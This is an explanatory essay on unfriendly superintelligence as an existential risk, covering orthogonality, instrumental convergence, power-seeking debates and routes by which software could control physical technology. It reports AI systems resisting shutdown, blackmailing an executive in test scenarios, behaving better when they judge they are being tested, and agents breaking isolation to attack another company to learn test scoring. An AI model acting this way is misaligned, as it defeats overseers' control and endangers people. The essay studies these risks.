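# Unfriendly superintelligence coupled with powerful technologies as an existential threat

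## What is meant by a superintelligence coupled with powerful technology?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some researchers regard it as the gravest long-term threat to human survival. Its goals might conflict with human welfare, and it might pursue them with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or machines that nobody has yet invented. The threat combines a system that plans and chooses with the physical means to carry out its choices. In 2016 the philosopher Emile Torres described this combination in a scheme that classes the machine as an agent and the weapons as tools.

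### Existential risk

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. A risk is existential if it is both global and terminal, so that the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

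In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) called the two halves of that definition extinction risk, the risk that everyone dies, and stagnation risk, the risk that people survive in a permanently and severely reduced state, perhaps with the life opportunities of present-day North Koreans or of our Palaeolithic ancestors.

Bostrom's definition of an existential threat excluded a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because he reasoned that humanity could eventually recover from either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the bar "unnecessarily high" and so pushed planetary-scale violence into a lesser category. This has some force as a moral complaint. But the strict definition is useful for assessing what a machine could do with a given weapon, because it requires us to determine whether the survivors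 could rebuild, which a death toll alone doesn't show.

Bostrom's wording also leaves it unclear whether "Earth-originating intelligent life" would have ended if a superintelligence killed every human, since the superintelligence would itself be intelligent and have originated on Earth. He clearly meant to include this case, since he lists it among his extinction scenarios. Torres's version avoids the problem by referring to the human species.

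### Superintelligence, friendly and unfriendly

Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces the idea of superintelligence, which is older than the word, to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" able to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom's early definition required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *From AGI to ASI*, describe a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A chess program meets none of these definitions, however well it plays, because it exceeds people in only one domain.

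A machine could exceed people by thinking faster or by thinking better. Torres illustrates speed with a calculation from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which shows that a human brain running a million times faster would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds and a thousand years in eight and a half hours. Nothing outside the machine would speed up, so a cell culture would still need days to grow. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind.

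The argument that a machine could think better than people starts from the premise that to understand a feature of the world, a mind has to represent it, which requires a concept of it. A chipmunk's brain cannot form the concept of a boson or of the stock market, so the chipmunk will never understand either. If human brains have similar limits, a machine with a different architecture might form concepts that no person can, and might then change the world in ways that people could observe but not explain. The argument is weakest in moving from chipmunks to people, because people extend their reach with writing, mathematics and instruments, and nobody has shown which features of the world, if any, remain closed to them. The argument that a machine could think faster than people does not depend on human brains having such limits.

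Bostrom's book adds a collective form, in which many lesser intellects work together. It does best on tasks that can be divided into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. For example, they do not assume that it could arbitrarily reshape matter with microscopic robots.

Genewein and colleagues report that by late 2026 AI systems have found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. On 21 November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of its model Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) described the proof as still under scrutiny, but three days later the commentator Zvi treated it as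 settled in *AI #196*. There is no agreement that any existing system is a superintelligence. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Elon Musk already uses the word for present systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta says only that superintelligence is very close. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats it as still ahead.

The word "unfriendly" goes back to Yudkowsky, who, as Burden recounts, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions, on the whole, benefit humanity. An unfriendly system has goals whose pursuit conflicts with human welfare, but it need not intend any harm. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. If intelligence is only skill at achieving any given goal, superior intelligence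 would not necessarily lead a system to correct a goal like this.

Researchers now say "misaligned" more often than "unfriendly". Burden defines alignment relative to a chosen entity, which might be one person, an organisation or the whole of humanity: an aligned system acts in keeping with that entity's values. For existential risk the relevant entity is humanity, so a machine that served a mass murderer would be unfriendly even though it was aligned with its owner.

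### From a list of outcomes to a list of agents

Torres dates the study of existential risk to a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie, *The End of the World*. Bostrom's paper of 2002 gave the field its first influential classification, and he sorted the risks by how things end:

- Bangs: intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity never reaches "posthumanity", a condition in which technology has raised human capacities beyond their natural limits.
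- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability. A badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, below nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and just above a genetically engineered organism. A flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out faulty goals also appears among the shrieks. Bostrom thus lists superintelligence as a separate risk alongside weapons and germs. He gives very little attention to the people who might use those weapons. For example, he says only that "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might create the engineered organism.

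Torres (2016) complained of this neglect in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, a short essay that came out some months before the full paper. In the full paper, an *agent* is anything that can choose its own actions in the world, whatever it is made of, and a *tool* is any technology that could help an agent get what it wants. The tools that matter most are "dual-use" technologies, which serve both good and bad purposes. For example, the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. A tool's potential for harm is realized only in an *agent-tool coupling*, when an agent uses it. An engineered pandemic, for instance, requires someone to engineer it. The essay allowed that this rule might have one or two exceptions but did not name them. Asteroids and supervolcanoes fall outside the scheme because no agent chooses them.

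The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which publishes the journal in which the paper appeared, illustrated the point with the analogy of a person with a gun to their head. That person would want to know how powerful the gun is, but also who is holding it, how stable the holder is and what might make them shoot (IEET, 2016).

Torres imagines two worlds. World X has many technologies that could each annihilate a species, but its inhabitants are peaceable and compassionate, and almost never resort to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Taking the inhabitants into account, Torres concludes that Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, although someone who only counted technologies would call X extremely dangerous and Y much safer.

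That conclusion depends on an assumption about accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that X has 1,000 such technologies and that each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that causes extinction. The risk of extinction is then about 1% per year and about 63% over a century, even if nobody commits a hostile act. Torres distinguishes *terror*, which is catastrophe that an agent causes on purpose, from *error*, which is catastrophe that an agent causes by mistake. Error is arguably the most likely way for X to end, and terror the greatest threat in Y. On Earth, there appear to be far more agents who might cause a disaster by accident than who would cause one deliberately. Comparing the two worlds shows that a list of technologies is not enough to determine the danger, but it gives weaker support to the idea that good intentions make a heavily armed world safe.

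Torres names five types of agent that might purposely bring about an existential catastrophe if they had sufficiently destructive tools: superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors (individuals or groups with private motives), ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. The earlier essay listed all of these except rogue states. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) added a typology by aim: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. It also recommends combining the scheme with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which instead concerns who would bear most responsibility if a global catastrophe had happened.

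### Why the machine counts as an agent

Most of the literature that Torres had read treated superintelligence as a technological risk, comparable to a virus or a bomb. Torres instead classifies it as an agent that could use powerful technologies. A narrow AI system, which performs well in a limited domain, remains a tool that any of the human agents could use. Torres argues that a system with human-level intelligence or beyond makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals, and so counts as an agent, because the definition of an agent does not depend on what the entity is made of. According to the earlier essay, the system does not have to be conscious either.

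Under this reclassification, the danger is that a superintelligence may be willing to use dangerous technologies. If the peaceful inhabitants of world X built an unfriendly superintelligence, their technologies would be much the same as before, but X would now have an inhabitant that might use them to do harm. Torres notes that programmers who deliberately made a machine hostile would also count as agential risks, although the machine would be the proximate cause.

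Torres's threshold is open to doubt because intelligence and agency are different properties. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. It holds that agency comes in several kinds and levels, and that current AI development increasingly draws on some degree of it. A system can therefore be partly an agent well before it is superintelligent. Superintelligence might also exist without agency. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses a model from the engineer Eric Drexler in which superintelligent capability comes from many narrow, task-specific systems, with no single machine pursuing goals of its own. Such a superintelligence would still be a tool, and the agents to worry about would be the people directing it. Torres's classification is best read as applying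 only to a superintelligence that chooses its own actions, and whether developers will build that kind is a separate question.

Torres argues that a superintelligence, even one that acts as an agent, is like terrorists and states in that it poses a direct threat only when coupled with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, synthetic biology (the design of organisms from genetic parts), nanotechnology or something comparable. It could use existing doomsday weapons or create its own. For example, it might feed false signals into early-warning systems so that states fire nuclear missiles at each other, or take over automated processes in a biology laboratory to make a pathogen. It might also build miniature factories that produce nerve gas or insect-sized robots.

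That last possibility does not quite fit the scheme, which fixes the number of technologies in each world. An agent able to invent its own tools would not be limited to those technologies. World Y has only one dangerous technology, but it would no longer have few tools once a capable enough machine appeared there. How much this matters depends on how much a superintelligence could build, and on what equipment and help it would need to start.

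The distinction between terror and error fits the machine less neatly than it fits people. Torres discusses superintelligence mainly under terror, yet the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator does not aim to kill anyone. It is also pursuing its goal correctly, and the mistake was made by the programmers who gave it the wrong goal. Torres does consider errors by the machine itself, and disputes the assumption that a more intelligent agent would make fewer of them, arguing that humans are the most intelligent animals and yet unintentionally caused climate change and the loss of biodiversity. One species is thin evidence, and people may do more accidental damage than chimpanzees because they have more powerful tools rather than because they make mistakes more often. But an agent with very powerful tools might need only one error to cause an existential catastrophe, so Torres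 extends the warning to a friendly superintelligence.

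## Why would such a system harm people?

A superintelligence might harm people out of malice or indifference, or by mistake. The arguments about indifference are the most developed, partly because they do not require anyone to want the harm.

### Malevolence

Torres draws here on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who in 2015 described many ways a malevolent machine could come about. Programmers might build one on purpose. Others might try to build a benevolent machine and fail because they misunderstood what to aim for or made a technical error. A "seed AI", which raises its own capabilities by rewriting its code, might also become malevolent as it does so.

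Deliberate malevolence requires someone who wants such a machine and has either the skill, money and computing power to build it or access to someone else's. Accidental malevolence also looks improbable, because hostility to people is a specific goal, and a design error could leave a machine with any of a vast number of goals, most of which have nothing to do with people. The exception would be an error that reversed a goal concerned with people, so that a machine meant to raise a detailed measure of human welfare tried to lower it. Torres thinks it more likely that a superintelligence would destroy humanity because people were in the way of its goals.

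### Indifference

Two claims support the argument that an indifferent machine would be dangerous. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named them the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The argument for it is short:

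1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can use that skill in the service of any goal.
3. So a high level of intelligence does not rule out any particular goal, however strange or harmful.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that the combinations are possible, not that they are equally easy to build. He thinks a machine that only wanted to count the grains of sand on a beach would be easier to build than one with human values.

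Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the conclusion. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". Bostrom's paper addresses this kind of doubt. A superintelligence would no doubt know what people value, but on David Hume's theory of motivation, a belief about what is good does not move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, a sufficiently strong desire could override the belief. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man so indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays that he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

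The reply refutes the idea that intelligence alone would make a machine kind. It does not address a more modest version of Mitchell's view, that a system would come to care about human values because its developers had trained it to. The orthogonality thesis has no bearing on whether training does this reliably, which is an empirical question.

Indifference would matter little if an indifferent machine stayed out of people's way. The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect otherwise. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals would not necessarily be harmless, and in a talk on the paper, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a chess-playing robot. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so by the standard of its own goal being turned off is a very bad result, and it would act to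 prevent it. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources, because both would help it to play more or better chess. Set out with its premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system has a final goal whose achievement depends on what happens in the future.
2. For almost any such goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable, and has better technology and more resources.
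3. The system is intelligent enough to recognise this.
4. Pursuing these means does not cost the system more, by its own standards, than it gains.
5. So the system will pursue them, whatever its final goal is.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word was misleading because it suggests an urge that a system feels and might resist. People fill out tax returns to avoid trouble, but we would not normally call that a drive. The distinction matters for safety because removing a machine's urge to survive would not remove its reasons for surviving.

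Omohundro and Bostrom also differ over how rational a machine would become. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would try to eliminate all its irrationalities, if it could do so without using too many resources, because each one is a way to lose resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up better off by its own standards. Bostrom replied that an agent has little reason to spend effort removing an inconsistency it does not expect anyone to exploit. He also listed cases in which an agent would have reason to change even its final goals, for instance to convince a partner that it would keep a promise.

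Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips shows how even a goal that appears to have a natural stopping point could lead to harm. Suppose the machine maximises expected utility, meaning that it chooses the action with the highest average value, weighting each possible result by its probability. After making 32 paperclips, it cannot be completely certain that all of them exist and meet the specification, so it checks them, which raises the probability of success from, say, 99% to 99.9%. Another check raises it to 99.99%. Each check gains less than the last, but if the machine has no other goal, checking is always better than stopping. More checks require more instruments, computers and energy. People use some of the same energy and materials, their bodies are made of matter that the machine could use, and they might switch it off. If removing them would increase its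 expected utility, the machine has a reason to do so, and its goal gives it no reason not to.

The example only works if extra checks use up nothing the machine cares about, a condition Bostrom states. If its designers had given it a small penalty for every unit of energy it used, it would stop once another check was worth less than the penalty. Designers might not be able to specify such a penalty without leaving loopholes. The example also requires that the machine be able to remove people. Bostrom thinks such a machine might cooperate while cooperation served its goal, then turn on people when its situation changed. Good behaviour from a weak machine would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

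A superintelligence could harm people even if its goal mentions them, because it could fulfil a plausible description of something people want in a way they do not want. Torres imagines one that is meant to eliminate human sadness and could do so by exterminating humanity. A machine that measured happiness by smiles might attach electrodes to people's faces to keep them smiling, and one that put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres might leave everyone alive but too euphoric to lead a meaningful life. Swoboda and colleagues compare the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat.

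### From misaligned systems to catastrophe

Bostrom's two theses leave open how likely any of this is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the worry into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or military strategy; make and carry out plans to achieve objectives; and have a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people.

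| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
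| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Changing only the third premise from 40% to 80% would be enough to double the original estimate. Readers who disagree with the total can identify which premise they dispute. For many it will be the third, on how hard it is to build safe systems, or the fifth, on whether a failure would spread.

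Carlsmith relies on a narrower form of instrumental convergence than Bostrom does. He imagines an AI system running an electrical grid. Because its objectives are flawed, it sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This is harmful but doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be far more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Carlsmith treats the claim that flawed objectives would lead to this more dangerous behaviour as an empirical prediction, which could turn out false. Training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power. He doubts that this would be easy, since such a system would have to understand that power would help it and yet consistently ignore this.

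### Would it actually seek power?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow criticizes the idea of instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence*. He separates the claim that power and resources would be useful to a machine from the claim that it would be rational for the machine to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would probably fail and would take time he would rather spend on other things. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

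Gallow then tests the second claim mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires nobody knows anything. Her desires assign a number *D(W)* to every way *W* that the world could turn out. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if she does *A*:

EU(*A*) = Σ *D(W)* · *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*)

He treats the numbers measuring how much Sia likes each outcome as random. They all have the same expected value, are as likely to fall above it as below it, and are independent of one another. For any two acts, even seizing a power station and dancing the Macarena, the difference between their expected utilities is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, so Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

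Sia is still somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, to keep her present desires, and to choose options that leave her more choices later. Suppose nothing is known about her tastes, and she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others. Today's prize has only a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she will usually wait. But the same tendency can lead her to risk death. If she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives, she will tend to play. Gallow concludes that these patterns give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

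Carlsmith gives a partial reply when responding to the observation that people often do not seek power. Most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How hard an agent works for power depends on the downsides of getting it, and for a superintelligence these might be small. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that Sia's downsides are small has assumed something about her desires.

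Gallow's answer is correct about Sia, but real systems are unlikely to resemble her. Her random desires extend to every detail of the world, including her own actions, so she is as likely to dislike acquiring a computer as to like having one. Developers instead train systems to get results, such as working software or a profitable trade, and money, time and computing power help with most of these. The tendency to seek resources would then come from rationality combined with the goals people choose to train for, not from rationality alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also defines convergence by what an agent with random goals would probably choose, as a way of representing ignorance. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the goals, but developers know something about them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops Gallow's point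 in this direction and finds that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about the systems, including technical ones about how they are built.

Another objection is that machines might want power, but not enough of it to wipe people out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare them to nation-states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about foreigners' welfare. This would be reassuring if a machine cared similarly about people. An entirely indifferent machine would not, but even slight concern for human welfare might lead a machine to spare people when it would lose little by doing so.

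Researchers also disagree about whether a rational machine would defend its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow found that an agent with random desires is more likely than not to keep them in many simple decisions. The two claims are compatible, because agents may tend to do something that rationality does not require. The tendency matters more for safety, since a machine that merely tends to protect its goals could still resist correction.

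In 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador raised a different objection, arguing that people want to survive and to dominate one another because evolution selected for those traits, and that machines will not have that history. But a machine can have other reasons to avoid being turned off. Omohundro's chess robot has no survival instinct and avoids it only because it could not then play chess. Carlsmith makes the same reply, but he finds a related argument stronger, which is that nobody was trying to prevent power-seeking as humans evolved, whereas AI developers can try to prevent it, and perhaps that is not very hard.

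Even if LeCun gave up his view on self-preservation, he could still expect people to catch a badly behaved machine in time. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared LeCun with Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what the technology can do now. They disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, while LeCun expects gradual development in which countermeasures keep pace with new dangers.

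### Mistake

A superintelligence with good goals could still cause a disaster if, as Torres argues, high intelligence is not strongly linked to avoiding errors. Torres calls this claim the "orthogonality thesis of fallibility" and points to environmental damage and the growing number of existential risks. Our ancestors faced only a handful of improbable natural risks, and human ingenuity has since unintentionally added many more. Torres suggests that a friendly superintelligence might add others that people could not understand.

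Torres attributes to Bostrom's 2014 book the contrary view that a superintelligence is less likely to make mistakes because it is more intelligent. *The Superintelligent Will* supports this view by arguing that better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions and so makes it more likely to achieve its goals. But it concedes that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain.

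Bostrom and Torres could both be right, because Bostrom's argument is about the chance of error in a given decision, and Torres's evidence is about the total harm that errors do. If a superintelligence made serious errors 100 times less often per decision than people do, but made 1,000 times as many decisions on which human survival depended, it would make ten times as many serious errors in all. A cautious machine could reduce that number by testing its plans and avoiding irreversible steps. Torres's argument is therefore a better reason to limit how many irreversible decisions any single agent makes than to think that intelligence doesn't help prevent errors.

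If designers mistakenly give a machine the wrong goal and it then pursues that goal on purpose, the catastrophe begins as an accident but continues as something close to a deliberate attack. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. A power-seeking machine would work against the people trying to correct the original mistake, and it might be better at planning than they are.

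### Evidence from existing systems

Some of these behaviours have appeared in experiments. Carlsmith describes an early example in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The agents earned rewards only for hiding or for finding the other team, yet they learned to take the blocks and lock them in place, and the hiders removed the ramps so the seekers could not use them. The agents were acquiring resources as an instrumental goal, although the researchers had apparently designed the environment to encourage tool use.

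*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested sixteen leading language models for harmful choices. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately closed off most harmless alternatives, so these figures do not estimate how often a model would attempt blackmail in real use. They do show that a model can choose a harmful means by reasoning about its situation, without any instruction to do harm. This counts against the idea that self-protective behaviour requires an evolutionary history, although a model that has learned from human writing may be imitating what people do in such stories.

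Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. This difference makes all such tests harder to interpret. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at telling a test from a real situation, so its good behaviour in a test would reveal little about what it would do elsewhere.

Other work suggests that capable models may fail without consistently pursuing a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and variance, which differs between attempts. A model with a stable wrong goal should show mostly bias. They found that variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer models spent reasoning and acting, and that in several settings larger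 models were less consistent than smaller ones. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For systems like today's, this makes harm by mistake more plausible than harm from a single-minded goal like that of Bostrom's paperclip maker. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could hardly carry out long and difficult plans if it acted that erratically.

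Even a test that catches bad behaviour may not identify the motive. Suppose a developer found that its model sometimes exceeded the limits of its authority. It might do so because the limits obstructed its task, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict, or because it misunderstood where they were. Clearer instructions would help if the model had misunderstood its limits, but would do little if it had knowingly exceeded them.

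## How could software gain control of physical technology?

A system with no way to affect the world could not hurt anyone, however clever or hostile it was. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) compares such a system to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can barely move or speak.

Sotos separates the "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus allowed him to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done in Switzerland. The distinction is close to the one Torres draws between agents and tools, except that Sotos also counts words as a peripheral system. Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense* helped to start the American Revolution just by changing people's minds. By this standard, a chatbot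 that only answers questions isn't isolated. It would be fully isolated only if nobody ever read its answers, and there would be little reason to build such a chatbot.

Software could gain control of physical technology in four main ways. People can give it access, or it can break into networked systems. It can get people to act for it by persuading, paying or deceiving them. It can also design new equipment and get people or machines to build it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the physical steps and treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. These steps matter because each one requires something that people might be able to withhold.

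### Access that people grant

An operator might connect an AI system to a factory, a power grid or a bank account because it does the work better or more cheaply than the staff. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) lists several reasons why people might release a system they could have confined. Competitors may be doing the same, or the owners may be criminals or terrorists. Some people might think the machine deserves its freedom, or feel sure it is safe. Others might be desperate, for instance if they are dying and hope it will find a cure.

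A system can also have control without anyone releasing it. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so no manager will risk their job by going against it.

This route requires equipment that obeys software and people who trust the software enough to connect it. Operators can block it by limiting what the system may do and by requiring human approval before irreversible actions. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that approval offers little protection if reviewers routinely approve everything. Reviewers need enough information, competence and time to judge an action, and they must be able to refuse it. A system may also have technical access beyond what its operators have authorised.

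Once an organization depends on software, it is hard to take back the software's access. A hospital or an electricity company might be legally and physically able to turn a system off but have no other way to run its services. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems and staff who still know how to do the work. Both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a company under pressure from competitors has a reason to give them up.

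Chin cites the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as an example of what can follow. After the market had spent years moving to automated trading, American share prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the selling by high-frequency trading algorithms that followed it. The crash is evidence that delegated decisions can go wrong faster than people can react. It is weaker evidence that people would lose control permanently, because prices recovered.

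### Breaking into connected systems

An AI system that nobody has given control of a machine might take control of it over a network. It would need a network path to a computer that controls the machine and a security flaw it could exploit. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked industrial control systems in 2010, reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet shows that software can wreck machinery, but people wrote it, probably without modern AI, so it doesn't show whether an AI system could mount such an attack by itself.

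In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in simulation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes this Anthropic model, announced in April, as a significant improvement at multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

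AISI found that a later version of the model managed this in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The later version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. As The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* explains, this second simulation imitates an industrial control system, so it is the closest of these tests to physical technology.

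The corporate network in AISI's simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring. A model that succeeds there might fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and shut it out. AISI is building harder tests with active defences. But many real networks are also poorly defended, so the results still give reason to worry about them.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the "Critical" rating for cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level in either of two ways:

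- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and build working attacks on them, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no model had reached "Critical" before. OpenAI based the "Critical" rating on evaluations of what Astra could do, rather than on attacks against the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model can do these things "with the right tools and access", which someone would have to supply or fail to withhold.

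Some people doubt that such abilities will lead to disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This counts against the idea that one capable model is enough to bring down the internet. It is less reassuring about a system with its own reasons to attack, because most people who used GPT-5.5 did not want to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI had tried to stop those who did.

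In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

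Astra took no part in the attack, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment. The agents reached another company's computers, not its machinery or anything else that could injure people. Still, their isolation failed, and they coordinated on a large scale in pursuit of a goal as ordinary as a test score. This is roughly what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, although a single incident in a hacking test can't show how common such behaviour is elsewhere.

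Defenders can disconnect the most dangerous equipment, repair flaws and watch for intruders. AI systems have drafted repairs for Linux, which suggests that AI helps defenders too. Sotos points out that protection is uneven, since the United States has worked for decades to prevent unauthorized firing of its nuclear weapons, while the systems that supply food, water and energy are connected to the internet without similar safeguards. He doubts that a country unable to stop 48 billion robocalls a year could defend those systems well.

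### Persuading, paying or deceiving people

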